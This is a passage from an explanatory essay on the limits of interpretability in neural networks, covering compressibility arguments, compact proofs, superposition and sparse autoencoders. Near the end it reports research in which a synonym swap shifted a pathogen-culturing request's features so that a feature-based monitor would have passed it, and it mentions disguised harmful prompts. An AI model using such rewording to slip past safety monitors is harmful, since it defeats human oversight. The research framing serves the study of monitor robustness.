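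A network may contain a higher-level pattern, but the sceptic is still right that someone has to show that it does, and show it again for the next network.

### Changing the pattern and watching the output

A pattern in the activations can pass Dennett's test even if the network doesn't use it. For example, a translation model's activations might closely track the length of a sentence even if no later layer uses that information. To find out whether the network uses a pattern, researchers change the pattern and see whether the output changes as they predicted.

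Suppose, for example, we claim that the second hidden unit of the exclusive-or network represents "both inputs are on". If we give the network the inputs 0 and 1 but force that unit from 0 to 1, the output drops from 1 to 0, as it would if both inputs were on. This supports the claim. But if we try inputs that we did not use to form the claim, such as 2 and 0, the unit again takes the value 1, although only one input is on. The unit measures how far the sum of the inputs exceeds 1, which matches the label in the four cases we started with.

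The same method works on language models. *Reading Made-Up Minds*, an essay defending interpretability, describes an experiment with a prompt in which Anna believes a cup is blue when it is red. Capable models correctly answer questions about both Anna's belief and the cup's actual colour. The essay reports that the models store the colour in one place, with no record of whose view it is, while a small set of directions elsewhere selects whether a question is about Anna's belief or the world. In several families of models, copying the activity along those directions from one prompt into another switched the answer between belief and reality without altering the stored colour. The claim is a good one to test because it specifies both what should change and what should stay the same. The essay also reports the same arrangement for fictional and counterfactual statements, which supports the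 claim. Evidence against it would be that the switch worked for Anna's cup but failed for other people and objects.

An explanation can predict the network's output correctly in every case anyone has tried and still describe a different algorithm from the one the network uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore require an explanation to match the network's activations at each layer as well as its final output.

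Failures also need careful interpretation. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) imagine a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everybody else's. The tutor should start to doubt that the student can do arithmetic, and a similar pattern in a model should make us doubt that it has the capacity it seemed to have. But some failures have other causes. Language models used to miscount the letter r in "strawberry" largely because they received the word as a few chunks, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as separate letters, so the mistake was weak evidence about whether they could count.

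Interventions can mislead in similar ways. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) reports that models sometimes contain many independent groups of components that do exactly the same thing, so deleting one group may change nothing even if it was doing what researchers thought. Models also sometimes use different procedures for variations of one task, so an explanation may be right about one variation and wrong about the next. A failed test is stronger evidence against an explanation if researchers have checked for duplicates and said in advance which inputs the explanation covers. If changing the supposed pattern then has no more effect than an equally large change in a random direction, they have good reason to think that the network does not use that pattern.

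## Is a trained network too complex for any short explanation?

A programmer can write the code that trains a network to recognise objects in fewer than a hundred lines. Training then produces millions of weights, and people who understand every line of the code still cannot say how the network tells a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, suggest that this gap may never close. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

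1. A meaningful understanding of a system requires a compact description of it.
2. Skill in a complicated world requires a great deal of information that nobody can compress.
3. So a network with that kind of skill has no compact description, and nobody can understand it in a meaningful way.

Lillicrap and Kording are tentative about this conclusion. They accept that someone may still find a compact way to describe trained networks, and suggest that if there is none, researchers might start trying to prove that.

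### Tic-tac-toe, Go and balloons

Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows just three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a comparable set of rules for Go. People have long tried to distil the game into instruction books, mostly without success. Lillicrap and Kording think this is because the rules for playing Go well have a heavy tail, meaning that a player who has learned any small number of the most useful rules could still improve a lot by learning the rest.

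They also stress how many possible games of Go there are, but this can't be the whole reason. In Nim, players take turns removing counters from piles. There are infinitely many starting positions, yet one rule is enough to play perfectly: write the pile sizes in binary, one under another, and whenever possible leave an even number of ones in every column. Whether a short explanation exists depends on whether good play follows a pattern, however large the game.

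Much of what people know about the world follows no pattern. Lillicrap and Kording give the example of balloons. Adults know that balloons are rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that red ones appear in a famous song. Nobody could derive these facts from a general law, so a person or network that knows them has to store them more or less one by one. People recognise roughly 30,000 categories of object and know something about each. In 2019, Lillicrap and Kording reported that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. People could not make sense of even the compressed versions.

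Hendrycks and Hiscott hoped to avoid this difficulty by describing networks at a higher level, as meteorologists do with the weather. But physicists can summarise a gas by its temperature and pressure only because its atoms are interchangeable and their past states soon stop affecting them. Lillicrap and Kording point out that brain cells are not like that, and a network's weights aren't either, since each keeps the value training gave it. The argument from incompressibility is therefore as much a problem for top-down explanations as for bottom-up ones.

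### Two terabytes and a kilobyte

In their essay for AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott make the argument by comparing file sizes. Ideally, they say, an explanation would fit in a person's short-term memory, which they take to mean less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which is two billion times as much as a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, engineers could probably build a far smaller model to do the same job.

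They also quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in a 2018 interview that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago". This is good evidence against simple rules, because programmers had strong reasons to find them and looked for decades. But an explanation could be too long to count as simple and still be far shorter than 2 terabytes. Cell biology, for example, doesn't fit in a paragraph, but people can still understand it. A thousand-page textbook contains around 3 megabytes of text, which is less than a six-hundred-thousandth of the model's size.

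The point about smaller models has a different weakness, because a short description can be very slow to use. A program that tried every continuation to the end of the game would play Go perfectly, and its code would fit on a page, but it would never finish choosing its first move. So even if no small, fast model could match a large one, the large one might still have a short description.

### The shortest program

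Kolmogorov complexity measures exactly how far a string of bits can be compressed. It is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and stops. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount, because a program in one language can include a translator for another. The string "01" repeated a million times has very low complexity, since a one-line program prints it.

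Most strings have no such program, and the proof only requires counting. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. To shorten one by more than k bits, we need a program of at most n − k − 1 bits. The number of programs that short is at most

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ − 1

Each program prints at most one string, and there are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ programs shorter than n − k bits. So of the 2ⁿ strings that are n bits long, fewer than one in 2ᵏ can be shortened by more than k bits. With k = 10, that is fewer than one in 1,024. For a random 2-terabyte file, the chance of saving more than a kilobyte is below one in 2⁸⁰⁰⁰.

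This sounds like terrible news for anyone hoping to explain a 2-terabyte model. But the theorem is about strings chosen at random from all the possibilities, and training doesn't choose weights that way. Someone could write a program that contained the training code, the data and the random seed (the number from which a computer generates all its "random" choices), and that reran the training. If the arithmetic repeats exactly, the program prints the same weights. So, up to a small constant,

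complexity of the weights ≤ length of code + length of data + length of seed

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without a training set. A short program and a seed determine everything about it, so its complexity is tiny however many weights it has. The bound is much weaker for language models, because the description would also have to include the training text. Ten trillion tokens at four bytes each would take up 40 terabytes, twenty times more than the weights, and compressing the text might not close the gap. We can't tell from the counting proof whether a language model's weights have a short description.

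The AlphaZero example also shows that a short description isn't always an explanation. "Run this training code with this seed" specifies the network completely but doesn't explain how it chooses a move, though knowing the laws of training might itself be a kind of understanding. Conversely, a random string has the highest possible complexity, but "it's random" covers everything important about it.

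ARC therefore turns to a second measure, sophistication, which counts only the structure. It is roughly the length of the shortest program that picks out a set in which the string is a typical member. In Dennett's striped picture with 10% noise, the best description took 472 bits, but only 50 of them described the stripes. The other 422 recorded which dots broke the rule. Nobody knows how much of a trained network's 2 terabytes is structure, but if the share were similarly small, the structure might have a fairly short description even though the file was nearly incompressible. ARC also suggests that a useful account of AlphaZero might be a series of programs, starting with the short and very slow one and getting longer and faster.

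### What the theorems prove

Two recent papers use Kolmogorov complexity to prove limits on explanation. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must disagree with it on at least one input. If a simpler program matched the model on every input, it would itself be a program for the model, so the model would be simpler than we supposed.

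This is true, but it follows almost directly from the definition. "Simpler" here means simpler than the shortest program that behaves like the model, which could be far smaller than the file of weights. The theorem also guarantees only one input on which the explanation and the model disagree, and that might be an input nobody will ever type. Rao also proves that an explanation that only has to hold near a particular input can always be at least as accurate as a global explanation of the same complexity.

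Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, bring in the complexity of the world, as Lillicrap and Kording did. They prove that four things cannot all hold together: a complex environment, good performance, a short explanation and complete faithfulness. Leaving out some small terms, their inequality is

surprise + length of explanation ≥ complexity of the right answer

Surprise is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, so it is low for a good model. Complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces the right answer from the question. The inequality holds because someone with a completely faithful explanation can calculate the probability of every possible answer, and then give short codes to probable answers and long codes to improbable ones. The explanation plus the code for the right answer describes that answer, so together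 they can't be shorter than its shortest description.

For a single question, the minimum length of an explanation is very small, because no answer needs a description much longer than itself. The answer to "Does this image contain a pedestrian?" takes one bit, and a 500-word reply fills about 3 kilobytes. The minimum grows when an explanation must cover many questions. Suppose a model confidently and correctly answers a million yes-or-no questions whose answers follow no pattern. An explanation that reproduces all those answers must contain about a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. This is the balloon argument in an exact form, and it sets a minimum length at least if the explanation has to include every fact stored in the model.

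Suzuki and Wang recommend giving up on complete faithfulness and instead explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. They note that their theorem doesn't cover partly faithful explanations or account for computing time.

### Lists, modules and rare cases

An explanation may not have to include every fact. A telephone directory with a million entries has no short description, but anyone who knows that it lists names in alphabetical order, each with a number beside it, understands how it works. If a network stores its knowledge of balloons similarly, we could explain how it looks facts up and treat the facts themselves as data. Lillicrap and Kording also divide brains and networks into compact principles and incompressible data, but they find the principles in the design and the learning rule, not in the trained network.

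Whether this reply works depends on how networks store what they know. A directory keeps its entries separate from the procedure for using them. Skill at Go may not allow that separation, because a strong player's choice could depend on thousands of small considerations at once, and the "data" would then be most of the mechanism.

Lillicrap and Kording's requirement of a compact description is also too strict if it means that one person must be able to take in the whole description. Suppose someone could divide a network into a million circuits and explain each in a kilobyte. Reading the full gigabyte at a kilobyte a minute would take nearly two years without stopping, but an engineer investigating one behaviour would need only the few pages relevant to it. However, a million circuits form about 500 billion pairs, so this works only if almost none of those pairs interact.

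An explanation can also leave things out, and for many purposes it only needs to be right about almost every input. Safety is harder because, as Hendrycks and Hiscott warn, the risks often lie in the rare cases that a summary omits. They quote Bob Rehder, a professor at New York University, who says that looking for explanations can lead people to search for general patterns and overlook exceptions. If an explanation is right about 99.99% of the billion requests a service handles each day, it is wrong about 100,000 of them, and people who want to misuse the system will look for those.

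In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) measured how wrong some existing explanations can be. They studied sparse autoencoders and transcoders, a related kind of network that imitates part of a layer's computation. Researchers usually check how well these networks match the original on sample text. Ladner and Althoff instead calculated a guaranteed upper limit on the mismatch for every input in a neighbourhood around each sentence, including versions with synonyms swapped in. In GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the limit rose in later layers. The largest mismatches they found by searching for bad cases also rose, so the trend isn't just a result of overly cautious limits. Their method does not yet work on a whole model.

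A lossy explanation is much safer if it specifies which inputs it covers. Engineers could then rely on it for those inputs and treat all others as unexplained, perhaps by having the system refuse them or pass them to a person. But they would need a way to recognise inputs it doesn't cover, and that makes the explanation longer.

### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

The debate so far has lacked a way to measure how good an explanation is for its length. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed one in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They reasoned that if we understand how a network works, we should be able to prove that it performs well without trying every input, and the better we understand it, the shorter the proof should be.

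Researchers trained 151 very small networks, built like language models and each started from a different random seed, to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The networks have one layer, in which a mechanism called attention sets how much weight each number gets. Inspection showed that the networks share a simple method. They give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller whole number, so that the largest dominates, and then copy whatever they attend to.

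Each proof is a calculation on a network's weights whose result is guaranteed never to exceed the network's true accuracy. Wherever the explanation leaves something open, the calculation assumes the worst. Gross and colleagues used the number of arithmetic operations as the length of the proof, and compared 102 strategies. These are four of them, with results averaged over the 151 networks:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
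|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million lists | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Use the network's division into parts | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up errors | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

The second proof is four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is almost as strong. It relies on the fact that if a network of this design gives the right answer for certain lists with at most three different numbers, it must also be right for the lists that mix those numbers. The two shortest proofs in the table save work by checking similar lists in groups. They count a whole group as wrong unless the network is guaranteed to get every list in it right, which weakens the overall guarantee. Some of the other strategies also replace part of the network's weights with the simple rule that larger numbers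 get more attention, which is only approximately true. Among proofs that used this rule, the guarantees tended to be stronger for networks that followed it more closely, even when the proofs were equally long, which suggests that the method does measure faithfulness.

Understanding the network also made the proof's length grow more slowly as the lists get longer. If the lists had eight numbers instead of four, the brute-force proof would be about 34 million times longer, while the second proof would be about four times longer.

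*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism. The strength of the guarantee measures the explanation's accuracy, and the efficiency of the proof measures its simplicity. This improves on asking whether an explanation sounds convincing. But the method measures simplicity by counting computer operations, and a person may find even a short calculation baffling. A guarantee of 95% also doesn't identify the inputs in the other 5%. The method also requires an exact definition of a right answer, which is easy to give for "output the largest number" and very hard for "write a helpful reply".

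### Noise

Gross and colleagues found a problem that may limit the whole approach. A network multiplies several tables of weights, and an explanation describes each table as a simple pattern plus small leftovers that look like noise. In practice the leftovers mostly cancel out, but a proof must cover the worst case, in which they all push in the same harmful direction. A hundred errors of size 1 with unrelated signs typically add up to about 10, but in the worst case they add up to 100, and each further multiplication widens the gap. When the team simplified every table separately, the calculated limit on the error was orders of magnitude above the true error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why the noise cancels.

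This is a better argument for incompressibility than file size. It implies that we could know every pattern in a network and still need a very long proof to show that nothing else matters.

The same problem has appeared in later work. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to avoid writing a new proof by hand for every network by giving a recipe for turning a crosscoder into a proof. A crosscoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes many layers with a single dictionary of features. The recipe bounds the error at each layer by multiplying the error from the layer before by the most that the layer could magnify it, then adding any new error from the layer itself. If every layer could double an error, ten layers could multiply it by about a thousand. For a small language model that writes children's stories, the recipe gives a meaningful guarantee for a single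 block of one layer but not for the whole model. The paper reports that Wu and colleagues (2025) had more success with smaller networks that had learned a generalisation of clock arithmetic, where a more detailed explanation gave stronger guarantees without making the proof any longer.

One way around the noise is to replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens, as Gross and colleagues suggested and ARC has pursued. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple type of network from its weights, without running it on sample inputs. Using about as much compute as N random trials, the algorithm sometimes estimated to within 30% the probability of an event a hundred times rarer than one in N. Random trials would almost certainly have missed such an event, so this could help with the rare cases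 that worry Hendrycks and Hiscott. However, these networks had random weights. Trained networks have learned structure, and an estimate that treats structure as noise can be badly wrong.

In *Competing with sampling* (2025), ARC predicts that networks will generally contain structures too complex for people to understand fully. It aims instead for explanations that may be as long and unreadable as the network itself, but that an algorithm can use to predict how the network will behave. ARC conjectures that an explanation of roughly that length always exists. If so, people could still get some of the guarantees they wanted from a short explanation, even if the sceptics are right that no short explanation exists.

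### How fast do explanations grow?

The argument from incompressibility would be much easier to judge if we knew how the length of a faithful explanation grows with the size of the model. Suppose a network with a thousand weights needs a 1-kilobyte explanation. If the length grows in proportion to the number of weights, a model with a trillion weights needs a terabyte, and Lillicrap and Kording are right for practical purposes. If it grows with the square root of that number, the same model needs about 32 megabytes, or ten thick textbooks, which a research field could manage.

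The evidence so far comes from tiny networks. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, measures an explanation by adding up how surprising each fact it relies on would be if it had arisen by chance. ARC counts the explanation as complete when this total is no more than the number of bits of selection that training put into the weights. Explaining a network with ten weights took about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 for some comparisons and 22 for two near-exact matches between numbers. But this explanation went through the network's behaviour region by region, and the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, so for a deep network this kind of explanation would soon be longer than the weights. ARC needed shortcuts to explain a network with 32 weights, and has not fully explained one with 432.

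An explanation's length also depends on how accurate it must be, and in the worst case it grows very quickly with accuracy. Rao considers functions whose output can't change faster than some fixed rate. We can approximate any of them by dividing the space of inputs into a grid and listing one output per cell, but with d inputs, halving the permitted error multiplies the length of the list by 2ᵈ. For a hundred inputs, that is a factor of about 10³⁰. A trained network might need a much shorter list, because it has structure that an arbitrary function lacks. In the experiment of Gross and colleagues, going from a 70% guarantee to 95% made the proof 16 times longer, and going from 95% to 99.9% made it four million times longer. The second increase came from replacing explanation with brute force, so a better explanation might have made it much smaller.

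Researchers could test whether trained networks have short explanations by training a series of models of increasing size on the same data, finding the shortest explanation they can for each at several levels of accuracy, and checking those explanations on both rare and common inputs. A short explanation that passed would prove that one exists, but failing to find one would prove little, since no general procedure can establish that a description is the shortest possible. Researchers could also set a minimum length by including a known number of patternless facts in the training data, since an explanation that reproduces the facts a model has learned must be at least as long as those facts. If the best explanations stayed close to that minimum as the models grew, most of what could not be compressed would be a list of facts. If they stayed far above it despite years of better methods, that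 would be strong evidence, though not proof, that the networks' skills are incompressible too.

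## Does superposition put a network's contents out of reach?

To explain a network piece by piece, researchers first have to find the pieces, which are rarely single units. One unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated properties of the text. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. A sceptic can argue that this overlap makes it impossible to tell which features are present, even for someone who can see every activation.

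### Five features in two dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated superposition in networks small enough to draw. One of these networks is trained to compress five features of varying importance into two numbers and then reconstruct all five. What it learns depends on how often the features are active. If they are usually on, it gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and drops the other three. If each is off 80% of the time, it stores four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. If each is off 90% of the time, it stores all five, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

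The opposite pairs show why overlap causes little error when features are rarely active. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through the arithmetic for two features that share a single number. The first feature adds 1 and the second subtracts 1, so the sign shows which one is on. This fails only when both are on, because they cancel to 0, as if both were off. If each is on with probability p, independently of the other, the average squared error is 2p². Storing one feature and ignoring the other would give an error of p. At p = 20%, the errors are 0.08 with sharing and 0.2 without it. At p = 1%, they are 0.0002 and 0.01, so sharing makes the error fifty times smaller.

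In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and all others are 144 degrees apart. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the rest. To read a feature back, the network measures how far the two stored numbers point in that feature's direction. With every active feature at full strength, the readings are:

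| Features on | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Suppose the network subtracts 0.31 from each reading and replaces anything negative with zero. In the top row, only feature 1 survives, at 0.69, and in the middle row, features 1 and 2 survive. In the bottom row, though, only feature 2 survives, even though it is off and features 1 and 3 are on. If features can have any strength between 0 and 1, no rule can fix this error, because directions 1 and 3 add up to 0.62 times direction 2. The two stored numbers are therefore the same as if only feature 2 were on, at 62% strength.

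Such collisions happen only when at least two features are active. If each of the five is active 10% of the time, two or more are active together for about 8% of inputs. If each is active 1% of the time, that falls to about 0.1%.

### Room for billions of directions

The directions in a pentagon are crowded, but spaces with many dimensions have far more room. If two directions each have 10,000 coordinates, all set at random to 0.01 or −0.01, their overlap is the sum of 10,000 products. On average, half of these are positive and half are negative, so they mostly cancel and typically leave an overlap of about 0.01 in size.

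Large overlaps are extremely rare. In n dimensions, the chance that two such directions overlap by ε or more is at most 2e^(−nε²/2). Among N directions there are fewer than N²/2 pairs, so some set of N directions has no overlap that large as long as

N < e^(nε²/4)

For n = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, this allows about 72 billion directions, all within six degrees of perpendicular to one another, compared with at most 10,000 if they had to be exactly perpendicular.

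Small overlaps between features add up when many features are active. If 100 other features are active, each contributing interference of about 0.01 with a random sign, the total is typically about 0.1, which a network can filter out. With 10,000 active, it would be about 1, as large as the signal. A network can therefore have a huge number of features only if few of them are active at once.

### More unknowns than equations

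The sceptical argument is algebraic. Suppose a layer has 10,000 units and represents a million features. Someone who knows every activation has 10,000 equations in a million unknowns. If such a system has a solution, it has infinitely many. On this argument, no method could determine from the activations which features are present.

This argument would be right if any combination of features could occur, but if at most k features are active at once, most of those solutions are ruled out. If two different combinations of k features produced the same activations, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2k directions that adds up to zero. So if no set of 2k directions can cancel in this way, only one combination fits. The pentagon meets this condition for k = 1, since no two of its directions lie along the same line, but not for k = 2, because any four directions in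 a plane can cancel.

Compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics that studies this problem, also offers a practical way to solve it. The method is to choose the feature strengths with the smallest total size among all those that would reproduce the activations. As Shi and colleagues explain, this recovers the features exactly if the directions in every small group behave almost as if they were perpendicular, and if the number of dimensions is at least some constant times k log(d/k), where d is the number of features and k is the number active at once. For a million features with 100 active, k log(d/k) is about 900. Suitable random directions meet the first condition. Reading each feature with a single fixed weighted sum requires more dimensions, and the number needed grows nearly as fast as k².

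These guarantees assume that we know the directions, but in a trained network researchers have to infer them from many examples of activations, which is a harder problem. Shi and colleagues describe proofs that this problem can be solved under particular assumptions, and other proofs that the most popular method finds the right directions only when the features are extremely sparse. Nobody has shown that the features of a large language model satisfy the favourable assumptions.

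A more general reply to the sceptic doesn't depend on sparsity. If two combinations of features produce exactly the same activations throughout a layer, the layers that depend on those activations will produce the same output for both. Researchers can see everything that later layers receive, so they have access to any information that the rest of the network can use, though superposition can make it hard to recognise.

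### Storing features and computing with them

A network has to compute with features as well as store them. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, asked how many neurons a network needs to compute new features from old ones when both are in superposition. In one of their tasks, the input is a long list of yes-or-no features, only a few of which are on, and the network must report whether both features are on in each of m′ chosen pairs.

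Storing m′ features can take as few as log m′ neurons, up to a constant factor, but computing them takes at least about √(m′ log m′) neurons and m′ log m′ weights. The simplest version of the proof counts possible tasks. The same architecture must handle every ordered list of m′ pairs, with only its weights changing between lists. A single set of m′ pairs can be ordered in m′! ways, so the weights need at least log₂(m′!) bits, or roughly m′ log₂ m′, to specify the task. A layer of n neurons has n² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, n² must be at least proportional to m′ log m′. Adler and Shavit also prove a version that allows some errors, and they construct a network that comes close to the limit.

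The bound implies that n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features. Leaving out the constant, that is around 7.5 million features for 10,000 neurons, compared with the 72 billion nearly perpendicular directions that fit in the same layer. This is mildly encouraging for interpretability, because for tasks like these the number of features a network computes can't be much larger than its number of weights, and it doesn't grow exponentially. But the bound applies to an architecture that must be able to do every task of a certain kind. A network that does one very regular task, such as checking all possible pairs, can do it with fewer neurons.

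### How a sparse autoencoder works

The most popular tool for pulling overlapping features apart is the sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that found the Golden Gate Bridge direction. It takes a list of activations h, converts it into a much longer list of feature strengths z, and tries to rebuild the original activations from z:

z = max(0, Uh + b)
ĥ = Dz + c
loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

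Each column of the table D is a direction, and together the columns form the dictionary. The first part of the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction ĥ. The second is a penalty of λ for every unit of feature strength, which pushes most entries of z to zero. Training adjusts U, D, b and c using unlabeled activations from perhaps 500 million tokens. People or language models then look at the texts that make each entry active and try to name what they have in common. TopK autoencoders, a later design, drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest entries.

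A low loss does not guarantee the right features. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" along two perpendicular directions, and the second is active only when the first is. A dictionary with a separate entry for each direction uses both entries for the word "short", which gives a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary that stores the sum of the two directions as a single entry for "short" reconstructs the activations just as well, with a penalty of only λ (or about 1.4λ if every direction must have length 1). Its "starts with S" entry is then inactive on "short", even though the word starts with S. Researchers call this absorption. Shi and colleagues report a case in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, in which an entry for words beginning with S was inactive on "short". The two directions in the example are perpendicular, so this failure comes from the loss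 function rather than from superposition.

### What the dictionaries get wrong

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had worked extensively on sparse autoencoders, reported a test of whether these were useful. The task was to detect prompts whose author intended harm, including prompts disguised with tricks that did not appear in the training examples. A linear probe, which is a single weighted sum of activations fitted to labelled examples, did almost perfectly even on the new tricks. A probe that used one dictionary entry couldn't fit the training examples. A probe that used about 20 could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new tricks. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of this gap. Linear probes also did worse when given only the autoencoder's reconstruction of the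 activations, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost relevant information.

The dictionaries did help the team notice accidental clues in its data, such as prompts that ended in brackets. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could do similar work. The test was one reason for the change of priorities that Hendrycks and Hiscott mention.

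These results count against sparse autoencoders, but also against the idea that superposition puts a network's contents out of reach. People who knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples could easily read harmful intent from the activations. Finding features that nobody has thought of is harder, and that is the problem sparse autoencoders were meant to solve.

Dictionaries also change with the random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They then matched up the entries, counting two as the same if their directions overlapped by at least 0.7. In dictionaries of 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, only 30% of entries matched. In dictionaries of about 33,000 entries for the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42%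 did. Even across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a typical dictionary's entries appeared in none of the others. Many of the unmatched entries had sensible interpretations, so each run was missing features that another run had found. Larger dictionaries agreed less, whereas we would expect them to agree more if they were converging on a complete list.

The disagreement may be less serious than it looks. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the entries that recur across seeds account for most of the autoencoder's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable entries matter little individually and mostly respond to rare, superficial features of the text, but together they occupy much the same low-dimensional regions in every run. If this is right, the regions are properties of the model, while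 the individual directions within them depend partly on the autoencoder. Whether such rival descriptions can all be right is a question about explanation in general.

Sparse autoencoders also leave a good deal unexplained. The Golden Gate Bridge dictionaries accounted for at least 65% of the variance in activations, so as much as a third may have been missing. For another model, Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues summarise, fitted the unexplained share with the formula

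0.186 + 2.708 × (number of entries)^(−0.317)

The formula gives 22% for a million entries and never falls below 18.6%, however large the dictionary is. The 18.6% limit is an extrapolation for one type of autoencoder, and nobody has proved that it applies to other methods.

A component's share of the variance also doesn't measure its importance. In another experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, researchers isolated a component that made up 6 or 7% of the variance of a typical concept's representation. When they swapped this component for another concept's, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped everything else. An unexplained fifth of the variance could therefore contain most of what determines the model's answers or almost none of it.

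### Plausible features in untrained networks

The most worrying evidence is that the usual methods find sensible-looking features where there should be none. Heap and colleagues, cited by Ladner and Althoff, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. Automatic interpretability scores, which measure how well a written label predicts when an entry will be active, were similar to those for trained models. In an older experiment on BERT, a language model from 2018, people looked for a common theme in the sentences that most activated a direction. They found one 80% of the time for the model's own units and 82% of the time for random directions, but only 14% of the time for random sets of sentences. Sentences with similar activations tend to be similar, so the sentences that most activate almost any direction will seem to share a theme.

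A convincing label is therefore weak evidence that a network uses a feature. Tests with known answers provide better evidence. Researchers trained one model on the moves of chess games and left another version untrained, then tried to reconstruct the board from the entries in each model's sparse autoencoder dictionaries. On a scale from 0 to 1, the trained model's best dictionaries scored 0.85 and the untrained model's scored 0.01. So sparse autoencoders pick up what a network has learned, though they scored lower than linear probes, which reached 0.98.

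Tests on artificial activations, made by adding up known features, give the clearest evidence on whether overlap is the problem. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tested recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, despite explaining about 71% of the variance. But in a variant where every feature was equally common, one type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them while another recovered 0.03%. The overlap was the same for both, so superposition alone can't explain the failure.

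### Rewording a sentence

Anyone who uses these features to monitor a model will also want them to stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. Ladner and Althoff compared the 20 most active features before and after rewording a sentence, in five families of language model. They divided the number of features that the two sets share by the number that appear in either, which gives 1 for identical sets and about 0.33 for sets that share half their features.

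| Model and tool | One word swapped for a synonym | Whole sentence rephrased |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, sparse autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, sparse autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, sparse autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, sparse autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.20 |

These are averages over layers. In the worst layer for GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, replacing one word with a synonym reduced the measure to 0.27, and rephrasing the sentence reduced it to 0.05, so only about 2 of the 20 features remained. In one example, a synonym swap changed the leading features for a sentence about culturing a pathogen to features about workplace culture, and an automatic monitor that relied on them would have let the request through.

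Part of the instability comes from the underlying model rather than the autoencoder. Swapping one word for a synonym changed the model's next-token prediction 21% of the time. If a model processes two similar sentences differently, a faithful account of it should also differ between them.

To separate the two problems, Ladner and Althoff retrained the autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2 to match the model across whole neighbourhoods of sentences, instead of only on samples. The retrained autoencoder used 81% fewer active features, and the guaranteed upper limit on its mismatch with the model fell by about 90%. Yet they could still prove that a feature would survive rewording for only 2 or 3 of the top 20. They attribute the remaining instability largely to the model. If they are right, autoencoders can be made much better, but even a perfect one would give an unstable description because the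 model itself is unstable.

### Avoiding the overlap

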